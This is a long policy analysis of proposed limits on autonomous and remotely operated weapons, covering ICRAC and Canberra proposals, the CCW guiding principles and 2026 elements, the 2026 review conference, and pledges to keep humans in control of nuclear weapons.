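Two armed machines cannot start a fight if they never meet, and some proposed limits would make such meetings less likely. ICRAC's 2009 statement proposed limiting the range of remotely controlled weapons and their deployment "in postures threatening to other states". The Berlin Statement added limits on how many such weapons of each class a state may have, how long they can stay out and how small they can be. It also said that a vehicle has no right to violate another state's sovereignty just because nobody is on board.

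These limits apply even when a person controls every shot. Human control does not stop a government from sending a drone where it would never risk a crew, but a drone with short range and endurance cannot circle for days off a neighbour's coast. Limits on numbers could also make a surprise attack by a swarm harder, and so reduce the pressure on a government to strike before it loses its own forces.

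The Canberra principles limit how long a weapon may operate autonomously, as well as where. It may do so only while the risk of unforeseen harm stays acceptably low, and a riskier mission needs approval from a higher level of command. The group had risk to civilians in mind, but a government could also base the level of approval on the risk of escalation. A captain might then be able to approve a patrol in home waters, while only a minister could send the same vessel into a disputed strait.

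Limits on deployment have precedents, such as the regional ceilings that a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe set for certain weapons. Marchant, Allenby and colleagues include it among many examples in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011). They recommended no particular rule for autonomous weapons, but listed options for negotiators, including restrictions on acquiring, researching, testing, deploying, transferring or using a weapon. They also warned that rules based on quantities or intended use can be exceptionally hard to verify without intrusive inspections.

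The Berlin Statement's limits on numbers would be hard to verify, because a state can keep drones in a warehouse. A distance rule would be easier, since a neighbour can see on its own radar whether a vessel has come within 20 kilometres of its coast, without knowing anything about the software. But distance rules are hardest to agree on in disputed waters or airspace, where they would be most useful. Each side there thinks the other is the intruder, and accepting a line may look like giving up its claim. "Threatening" posture is harder to define than distance, because a patrol that one government considers routine may alarm another.

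### Which weapons a machine may carry

The 2009 statement proposed a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons and a ban on robot weapons in space. The Berlin text kept the space ban but limited the nuclear one to "new kinds" of autonomous or remotely operated systems, which seems to exempt existing ones. The Chinese draft only requires AI-enabled nuclear and chemical systems to comply with the norms of their own fields.

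A ban on nuclear-armed drones would limit the damage if a drone malfunctioned, got lost or fell into the wrong hands. It would not prevent the first clash, because conventional weapons are enough to start one. It might help afterwards, if a government that saw a drone approaching knew it could not be carrying a nuclear weapon and so felt able to wait. But to know this, the government would have to trust the other side or inspect the drone.

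The ban would also not restrict conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces, such as the NATO swarms in Laird's imagined Baltic war. A ban on armed robots in space might help more with this problem if it kept them away from the satellites that warn of missile attacks.

### What happens after a fault or a lost signal

International law has regulated weapons outside their owner's control since 1907. The Hague convention on naval mines, cited by Marchant and colleagues, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the state's control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

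By the same principle, an armed drone that loses contact with its operators would have to hold its fire and return home or land. This would extend the old rule, since the convention concerns mines and torpedoes. An advantage is that the drone would only have to detect whether it still has a signal.

Rules for malfunctions are harder to write. One of the US Defense Department's five principles for military AI is that systems must be "governable". *Taming the Killer Robot* (Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt) explains that this means people can neutralise a system that shows unintended behaviour. The US directive on autonomous weapons also aims to make unintended attacks less likely.

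A system is easiest to neutralise when people are beside it. According to CNAS (2015), the crew of a defensive weapon can physically disable it if it does not respond to their commands. No one can do that with a drone 500 kilometres away. But people nearby may also be the first victims. Marchant and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun that accidentally killed South African soldiers. An off switch also helps only if someone notices the fault in time, and a weapon may show no sign of a fault before it misidentifies a patrol boat and fires.

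The Hague approach's lost-signal rule has an obvious military drawback, because anyone with a good jammer can disable a drone that holds fire when it loses contact. CNAS gives enemy jamming as one of two main reasons why armed forces want autonomous weapons. The Canberra principles take nearly the opposite position to the Hague approach. They accept autonomy as a way to achieve a result "when other forms of control are denied", so a lost signal can be the reason for having an autonomous weapon.

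### Which proposals are about preventing war

Only some of the authors wrote their principles with the outbreak or escalation of war in mind.

| Proposal | How it treats the outbreak or escalation of war |
|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2009 statement | Lists a lower threshold of armed conflict first among the matters for discussion |
| ICRAC, Berlin Statement | Warns of faster warfare and regional and global instability, and reserves decisions to begin combat or war for people |
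| ICRAC essay | Warns that machines in confrontation could start violence through unforeseen interactions |
| Canning | Does not mention it, apart from a remark that needless destruction can prolong a war |
| Marchant and colleagues | Discuss whether cheaper war encourages unjust war, but propose no rule |
| Anderson and Waxman | Discuss easier resort to force and reject it as a reason to forgo the weapons |
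| Canberra group, in E-International Relations | Does not mention it |
| Galliott and colleagues | Want shared guidelines on how rival weapons interact, to avoid unintended escalation |
| Defense AI and Arms Control Network | Warns of "lowering of the threshold of war" in the preamble |

The proposals that name war as a danger differ on how it might start. The 2009 statement and the Chinese draft warn of governments becoming more willing to fight. The ICRAC essay and Galliott and colleagues also discuss fights that no government chose. Human control over each shot addresses unchosen fights fairly directly, but it does not make a government more reluctant to choose one.

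Marchant and colleagues cite Asaro's worry that lower casualties make war easier to start. They add that nobody is obliged to make war as harmful as possible, and suggest informing and monitoring the officials who decide when to use force.

Anderson and Waxman object that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to make leaders more cautious treats those people as hostages. They also say that the argument would count against any technology that makes war safer for one's own side. This is a good reason not to reject autonomous weapons on that ground alone, but it does not show that the danger is small. Limiting where drones may patrol would reduce the danger without putting soldiers at risk.

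### Two patrol drones in disputed airspace

In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring states, one north of the other, claim the same stretch of sea. Each patrols the air above it with armed drones that return fire automatically. Two of the drones approach each other head-on. When they are 12 kilometres apart, the northern drone measures the range with a laser, and the southern drone's sensor wrongly reports a missile launch. The southern drone fires. The northern drone detects the real missile and fires back before it is hit. Both crash into the sea, and other drones that received their data turn towards the area.

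Many of the proposed rules would have made no difference. Neither drone carried a nuclear weapon. Each attacked a machine, as Canning recommended, and there were no civilians to protect. A ban on firing first would also have failed, because the southern drone's sensor showed that the north had already fired.

An agreement to keep armed drones 20 kilometres apart would have prevented the encounter. Both sides would lose some coverage of the area. If only the south obeyed the agreement, northern drones could push the southern ones back by approaching them, and the southern government would probably not tolerate that for long.

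The two states could instead patrol with unarmed drones, which could only watch and record. To stop a real intruder, the south would have to send a fighter jet. The jet would arrive later and carry a pilot, so a mistake at that stage could be much more dangerous.

A rule that a person must approve every shot at another aircraft could have stopped the exchange before it began, provided the southern operator had some way to see that the alarm was false, such as a second radar that showed no missile. But when an alarm is real, waiting for approval could mean losing the drone. A missile 12 kilometres away that closes at one kilometre per second arrives in 12 seconds, and the operator might need 20 seconds to check the second radar and decide.

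Whether that cost is acceptable depends mainly on how often alarms are real. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the value of the drone and H the harm from a mistaken shot. Assume, generously to automatic fire, that shooting back would always save the drone. Holding fire is then the better policy if (1 − p)H is greater than pD, or

H > D × p/(1 − p)

In the earlier example of a peacetime fleet, false readings outnumbered real attacks by about seven to one, so p would be about one in eight. Holding fire would then be better if a mistaken shot did more than one-seventh as much harm as the loss of a drone. For a drone worth $30 million, that threshold is about $4.3 million, and an unintended battle between two states would surely do far more harm than that. The same rule would be much harder to justify in a war in which nine alarms out of ten were real, because the harm from a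 mistaken shot would have to exceed $270 million.

The assumption behind these figures overstates the benefit of automatic fire, because destroying the northern drone would not stop a missile it had already launched. The southern drone could protect itself better by turning away and releasing decoys. It could do both automatically, and neither would hurt anyone if the alarm was false. A person would still have to approve any shot at the northern drone.

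This arrangement uses an advantage machines have over crews. Marchant and colleagues note that a robot does not need to protect itself when it is unsure of a target, and the Arms Control Association reports the related claim that machines could delay returning fire because they have no instinct for self-preservation. But if a government's drones never shoot back quickly, its opponent may start shooting them down as a low-risk way to apply pressure.

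If the north jammed the southern drone's radio link, no one could approve the drone's actions. Under a rule modelled on the Hague convention, it would hold its fire and fly home. The north could then clear the airspace of southern drones whenever it liked by jamming them. In peacetime the south could protest and send another drone, but in a war it would lose the use of its fleet.

The south could stop an automated exchange from growing without the north's agreement. In the earlier model of return fire, growth depended on the product of the two sides' settings. If southern drones never fire back automatically, that product is zero, however aggressively the north has set its own drones. The north could still fire first, and either government could still order an attack later.

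### The risk of losing to a faster opponent

The main objection to all these rules is that a state that follows them may lose to one that doesn't. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues that most proposed restrictions are well intentioned but often ill informed, and highly likely to weaken national security and cause deaths. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly wrote in *Human Machine Teaming* (2018) that "we are in a race with our adversaries" to combine people and machines effectively.

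Air combat is the objection's most convincing example. Anderson and Waxman point out that future aircraft may turn and react faster than any pilot could, and that their weapons may have to work at the same speed. They expect a future American opponent in Asia to have fewer scruples about autonomous weapons, and think allies in the region might therefore want the United States to move faster.

The Berlin Statement rejects the claim of military necessity. It welcomes the prospect that human control would make armed robots less effective, "particularly against each other", and calls this a form of arms control that states could verify and enforce. This is a good answer if both sides obey, but it does not help a state whose opponent cheats. Verification is the weakest part of the case, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Galliott and colleagues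 argue that inspectors could not tell the two apart without deep technical access, and that a ban would encourage secret programmes.

A better reply is that some rules would put a military at a much greater disadvantage than others. Even the strictest proposals exempt point defence, where speed matters most. Requiring human approval on peacetime patrols means losing an occasional drone, and a state could relax the requirement once a war had begun. The rule would be hardest to keep in a crisis before war, when each government will be tempted to relax it early in case the other does so first.

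The objection also covers only what happens after a war has started. Suppose a government values peace at 1, victory in a war at 0.6 and defeat at 0. With a 50% chance of victory, a war would be worth 0.3, a loss of 0.7 compared with peace. Faster weapons that raised the chance of victory to 60% would reduce that loss to 0.64. But if the same weapons raised the yearly chance of war by more than about 9%, for example from 2% to 2.2%, the government would be worse off with them.

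These figures leave out deterrence. If an opponent is more likely to attack a slower force, the rules could raise the chance of war. The strength of this objection depends on whether automatic fire prevents more deliberate attacks than it causes unintended ones, and nobody has measured either number. Automatic fire by a drone patrolling disputed airspace seems unlikely to deter much, because losing the drone would hardly change who would win a war.

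Another reply came from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK in German), which urged Western states to accept voluntary limits while they still had a technological lead and could set the terms of arms control. This argument is weaker for drones now that China and many other countries make their own.

Anderson and Waxman accept much of the military objection but still want rules. They think a treaty would fail, because the states that matter most would stay out and because autonomy will develop in steps too small to define. They want the United States to develop its own standards from the earliest stage of research, be open about how it tests and reviews weapons, and persuade its allies to do the same. Such norms might later support export controls, and they would make it politically harder for rivals to sell or use weapons that fell short. The process would be slow, and the standards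 they describe concern lawful targeting. To prevent two patrol drones from starting a battle, states would also need standards for how their weapons behave towards each other.

Paul Scharre has proposed that states negotiate "rules of the road" and "firebreaks" for armed autonomous systems. At the Geneva talks in 2015, a speaker for ICRAC asked whether such negotiations would legalise killer robots as much as make them safe. The same speaker conceded in The New Atlantis (2015) that if states did place automated networks of sensors and weapons in confrontation, he would want them to be talking, though he doubted that it would work.

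## What the Geneva weapons talks made of these principles

The Geneva talks where ICRAC's speaker raised that doubt take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They have produced two agreed texts, eleven guiding principles in 2019 and a longer set of "elements" in September 2026. Both mainly concern how weapons are used once a war has begun, partly because of the treaty's purpose and partly because of how its members make decisions.

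### A treaty about cruel and indiscriminate weapons

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to restrict conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or that strike soldiers and civilians alike. Almost all its rules about particular weapons, such as landmines and incendiary weapons, are in protocols that members negotiate separately. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and campaigners often cite it as a precedent for autonomous weapons. But the newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, published by the advocacy group Lex International.

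The treaty's purpose suits some objections to autonomous weapons better than others. Whether such weapons can tell a soldier from a farmer is a classic CCW question. The danger of a clash between two drones over an empty sea is harder to raise, because the drones may hurt nobody and hit exactly what they aimed at. The treaty's preamble recalls the duty not to use force and expresses a wish to build confidence among states, but the rules apply in armed conflict. Under the ICRC's definition, the uncrewed vessel's attack on the patrol boat could begin an armed conflict, so the rules might cover the shot, but they would not cover the earlier decision to send the vessel into waters that both states claim.

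CCW members did consider the outbreak of war at first. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator, called for a pause in the development of autonomous weapons. The members then held informal expert meetings every year from 2014 to 2016. The 2016 meeting recommended subjects for further work, including the weapons' effects on regional and global stability, the risk of an arms race and the threshold for armed conflict. Later that year the members created the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Its 2023 mandate, reproduced in United Nations (2025), still refers to those recommendations. But it places the group's work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention", and the Convention is part of humanitarian law.

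Both camps could also argue from humanitarian law. States that wanted a treaty could try to extend that law, and the others could argue that it was already sufficient. No comparable body of rules covered how rival machines should behave when they meet.

The CCW works by consensus, so it adopts a text only if no member objects. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Governments do not decide independently, but the calculation shows why drafters remove whatever the most reluctant state dislikes. The advantage of consensus is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted any text the CCW adopts, which would not be true of a treaty written without them.

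### The eleven guiding principles

The experts affirmed the guiding principles in August 2019, and the CCW's members endorsed them that November. Only three of the principles use the word "must". Under these three, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons; states must ensure accountability, including by operating weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control; and a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use.

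The other principles are softer. One is that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Under others, states should assess and reduce risks during design and testing, and consider the dangers of hacking, proliferation and acquisition by terrorists. They should also consider how the technology could help them comply with the law, and avoid hampering its peaceful uses. Another principle is that these machines should not be described as if they were human.

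None of the eleven guiding principles requires a person to approve an attack. The experts agreed instead that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, should ensure that the weapon's use complies with international law. The navy in the first example could argue that it met this standard when its engineers set the vessel's target profile in port.

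Neither escalation nor the threshold for armed conflict appears in the principles, although the 2016 meeting had recommended studying the threshold. The principle on reducing risks comes closest, but a navy could assess every risk to civilians without considering how a neighbouring government would react to its patrols. The last principle describes the CCW as seeking a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations, and keeping the peace between states does not fit neatly under either.

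### The elements of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft by its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. The group had to finish by Friday 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair suspended the meeting and stopped the clock so that delegates could return in the evening to complete the report. They adopted it early on 5 September, although it counts as a text of the 4th.

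In den Bosch summarised the result the following week at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, and set out prohibitions and regulations. They also require control and human judgement, list measures to reduce risk, and deal with responsibility and accountability. India told the same meeting that the elements build on the eleven guiding principles and make them more concrete.

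#### Which weapons the elements cover

The group had failed for years to agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, described them as a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On the last day, In den Bosch explained that the final definition also depends on what a system can do. The group had rejected proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function.

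This makes the definition fairly broad. A ship's missile-defence gun with an automatic mode would seem to be covered even if its crew normally aims it by hand. But the chair's explanation also distinguishes between a category of targets and a specific group that people have chosen. A drone that looks for any radar of a certain type chooses its own targets within a category, so the definition covers it. If officers send the drone to attack one particular formation they have identified, the definition may not cover it.

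#### Human judgement and control

A November 2024 version of the draft treated human control and judgement as essential, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. ThePrint reported that by March 2026 the phrase was "context appropriate human judgment and control". It was "control and human judgment" when the American and Turkish delegations spoke about the final text in September.

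The new word order may matter because "human" describes both judgement and control in the March wording, but only judgement in September's. A state could argue that a limit programmed into a weapon is a form of control even if nobody can intervene after launch. Italy told the preparatory meeting that people could exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly, which would fit this reading. France, however, understood the report to reaffirm that humans exercise control over autonomous systems.

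Türkiye put its interpretation on the record before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said one paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions within limits that a person has authorised in advance, "including for self-protection and navigation".

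Self-protection set off the fight between the two patrol drones over the disputed sea. On Türkiye's interpretation, the southern drone's mistaken shot would be acceptable under the elements if an officer had authorised automatic return fire before the flight. Other states need not share that interpretation, but the agreed phrase is vague enough to give each government considerable freedom to keep its current settings.

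#### What was cut at the end

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered all international law. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's statement to the preparatory meeting supports its account. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

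Two of these cuts affect the risk of escalation. One narrowed a reference from all international law to humanitarian law, which leaves out the UN Charter's rules on when states may use force. A weapon could therefore satisfy the elements while carrying out an attack that the Charter prohibits.

The loss of the predictability requirement is more serious in practice. Humanitarian lawyers want predictable weapons because commanders cannot protect civilians from effects they cannot foresee. Predictability would also help prevent unintended battles. The requirement could have obliged states to test how a patrol drone behaves when a rival's software reacts to it. Part of the idea remains, since In den Bosch said the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Each state decides whether those effects include an opponent's reaction.

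The chair's summary does not list escalation among its subjects. The list ends with responsibility and accountability, and the control it describes is meant for compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The elements may still prevent some incidents, because a navy that understands its weapons better is less likely to fire on the wrong vessel.

| Earlier proposal | Guiding principles, 2019 | Elements, September 2026 |
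|---|---|---|
| People remain responsible for the use of force | Kept | Kept |
| A person decides on each use of force (Berlin Statement) | Weakened to "human-machine interaction" | Partly restored as "control and human judgment" |
| No autonomous weapons at all (ICRAC, 2014) | Dropped | Narrowed to prohibitions based on humanitarian law |
| Commanders can foresee a weapon's effects (Canberra group) | Weakened to assessing and reducing risks | Partly kept: people must be able to understand anticipated effects |
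| Limits on numbers, range and threatening deployments (ICRAC, 2009 and Berlin) | Dropped | Not among the subjects the chair listed |
| People decide whether to begin combat or a war (Berlin Statement) | Dropped | Not among the subjects the chair listed |

### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most states that want new rules favour a two-tier approach, in which an instrument would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France told the preparatory meeting that the September report confirms this structure. The two-tier approach is much easier to negotiate than the complete ban that ICRAC demanded in 2014, because a state could keep its missile defences and accept rules on how to use them.

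The main dispute is over what belongs in the prohibited tier. According to Human Rights Watch, the elements restrict systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But that law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so a ban on those alone would change little. Türkiye said that every "must" in the text reflects an obligation states already have.

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called for the prohibited tier to be extended to autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A house that soldiers have occupied can also become a lawful target because of how they use it, but the ICRC does not want to leave that judgement to software because it requires understanding the situation. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has also called for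 a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and on systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, as Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

These proposals would protect civilians considerably more than the September elements would. They would be less useful for preventing a war between two governments already close to one. A naval patrol boat is military by nature, so the ICRC's rule, like Canning's, would still let the uncrewed vessel fire on it. A ban on unpredictable systems would help more, provided that states had to consider how their weapons behave near other states' weapons.

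Measures against escalation would fit most easily in the regulated tier, for example as limits on where a weapon may patrol or for how long. France has named several subjects that need more work, including whether a system should be able to change the parameters of its own mission. A drone that can extend its own search area might chase a target across a border without anyone having decided that it should.

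### Arguments for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty mainly fear that nobody will be answerable when a machine makes the choice, because humanitarian law places duties on states and people, and that the technology will spread faster than diplomats can work. Austria warned in September that differing national interpretations could undermine the law and that another round of discussion would settle nothing. Panama doubted the value of more talks without a mandate to negotiate, and suggested cutting them to at most five days if the group's mandate stayed much the same.

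Campaigners say that such weapons are already in use, but experts told the German news agency DPA that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. They may disagree partly because they define "fully autonomous" differently. Even if none are in use yet, supporters of restrictions can reasonably argue that it is easier to restrict a weapon before armies depend on it, as states did with blinding lasers.

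Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. It told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. Two neighbouring states could then adopt incompatible rules for the same stretch of sea.

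The United States also opposes a binding treaty, but it has been more willing to work on the details. It praised the definition and the passages on human judgement, and asked for more time to explain how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. It proposed technical subgroups and more meeting days each year. It also suggested that states voluntarily share information on how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons, as a way to build confidence and transparency.

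Of the positions taken in these talks, that suggestion probably comes closest to addressing the problem of misread intent. If two navies explained which of their vessels return fire automatically, each would be less likely to mistake a programmed reaction for a political decision. But the exchange would be voluntary and would concern legal practice. A captain would want to know the vessels' actual settings, which states have good military reasons to keep secret.

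China's position is less clear. In September it supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, lists China among the states that supported a new protocol in November or were open to one. In 2022, however, China proposed a very narrow category of "unacceptable" weapons, whose features included having no human control throughout the operation and being impossible to stop. Hardly any armed force wants such a weapon, so banning that category would restrict China little. The ban would not affect a drone that fires automatically but returns when ordered.

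Israel also opposes binding rules. At earlier sessions it argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that greater precision could spare civilians. The point about precision has some force for a weapon used in a city, but none for a clash between two drones over open water.

Stop Killer Robots wants a protocol negotiated within a strict one-year deadline. According to Løvold, the coalition considered a mandate for anything less a "meaningless waste of resources". The ICRC also wants a binding instrument, and before the September session it called for negotiations in 2027.

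Reports give very different figures for the number of states in favour, partly because they count different things. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument, including some outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch counted 76 that had supported moving from the September text to negotiations, of which 70 were CCW parties. Those 70 are about 55% of the CCW's membership, which is enough to win a vote but not enough when decisions require consensus. Reports also disagree about where some governments stand. IBTimes UK lists France and Germany among the supporters of a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the opponents. France itself said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument and would work with states that saw the matter differently.

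### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh had to decide what to do with the elements. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, after which the group would submit a draft protocol. On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

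Six days later a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The vote was a strong sign of impatience, but "an instrument" can be voluntary, so the 163 states had not all endorsed a treaty.

#### Five days in Geneva

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda that day by demanding that observers, such as the ICRC and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand, but decisions required consensus, so Russia's objection was enough, and the session was adjourned. Russia had raised a similar objection two years earlier, as Varella (2024) recounts in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. It accepted the rules of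 procedure only on condition that observers' participation was restricted, and the whole annual meeting was held informally.

Procedural objections let a state delay a decision without defending a position on the weapons themselves. In 2026 they forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (The Express Tribune, 2026). They also took time from the conference's other work. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, regretted that members had been unable to review how states were carrying out the existing convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in a dispute over the exclusion of several non-member states from the negotiations.

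Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. The United States proposed taking five years to write non-binding guidelines. It said Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week, but it did not accept a binding treaty. Diplomats told The Guardian that the American delegation had looked for wording everyone could accept, while Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks.

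#### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The talks ended after four on Saturday morning, following hours of argument over a few words. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", but its source was a Swiss French-language broadcaster, and the French *élaborer* can mean either.

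To elaborate on something ordinarily means to add detail, and *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, described the decision as an agreement to extend discussions. In diplomacy, "elaborate" can also mean to draft a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted one five years later. A UN working group has had a mandate since 2014 to "elaborate" a binding instrument on multinational companies, but has not finished. Unlike the CCW's mandate, both of these specified that the result would be binding.

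CCW mandates have used the verb "elaborate" before. After the 2021 review conference, Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" was ambiguous. In 2023 the task became to formulate "elements of an instrument", and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument. Each mandate has been somewhat more definite than the one before, so the campaigners' complaint that states have merely agreed to keep talking is a little unfair. But getting from measures to an instrument took five years, and the members still disagree about whether the instrument will bind anyone.

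The group of experts must now recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

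Both judgements are defensible, but the consensus rule makes a binding result by 2028 unlikely unless Russia and the United States change their positions. Either could accept two years of drafting and then object to making the result a protocol. Some observers and former military officials already want states to consider a process outside the CCW. A government could still propose rules within the CCW for armed drones that meet in disputed airspace, but it would have to persuade the other 127 members that a treaty about how battles are fought should also cover preventing them.

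## Pledges to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and major operations

Some governments that resist a treaty on autonomous weapons have been quicker to promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States and China appeared to extend that promise to "major" military operations of any kind, though in much looser wording.

### The nuclear pledges

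In a July 2022 paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. Under that wording, people must take part in warning a leader that missiles are on the way, in making the decision, and in carrying out the leader's order.

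In May 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, urged China and Russia to make a similar statement. China did so six months later, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An official Chinese summary included the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). But the Lima statement covers only the decision itself, not the steps that inform it or carry it out.

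American law focuses on how a nuclear launch order is carried out. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This statement of policy carries no penalty for a breach. A bill introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money for nuclear launches by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Frudd (2026) notes in *Bessent* that Congress also has not passed two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI.

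In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the following month. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already endorsed human control in 2022 and 2024, so it probably opposed the resolution because it did not want other states to set conditions for systems it was rebuilding.

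India told the same committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, 75 states that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on every nuclear-armed state to keep its weapons under human control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), so the appeal does not commit any of them.

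### The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on CNBC, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" or SI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

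These are three different rules. If a person must be involved in *any* military decision, a warship's missile defences could not fire in automatic mode. A rule about major *actions* would permit automatic fire, but might require a person to stay involved throughout an offensive. An officer could satisfy a rule about *launching* a major operation by ordering the offensive to begin, whatever the machines did afterwards. Bessent was answering questions in an interview, so his words should not be read as closely as a treaty's, but they are the fullest American account of the understanding.

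NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that Bessent was with Trump at the start of the meeting. American diplomats in Geneva also said that the presidents had discussed human control over autonomous weapons. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of their contents or when the two governments would negotiate them.

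China's account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view of what they should do, and does not mention military decisions. Xi had already called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House in September, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

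Later reports added little confirmation. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for comment on the agreement before Frudd's article appeared. The following week VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks had included the agreement. China seems neither to have publicly endorsed Bessent's wording nor to have disputed it. In Lima, by contrast, the two governments had published matching accounts.

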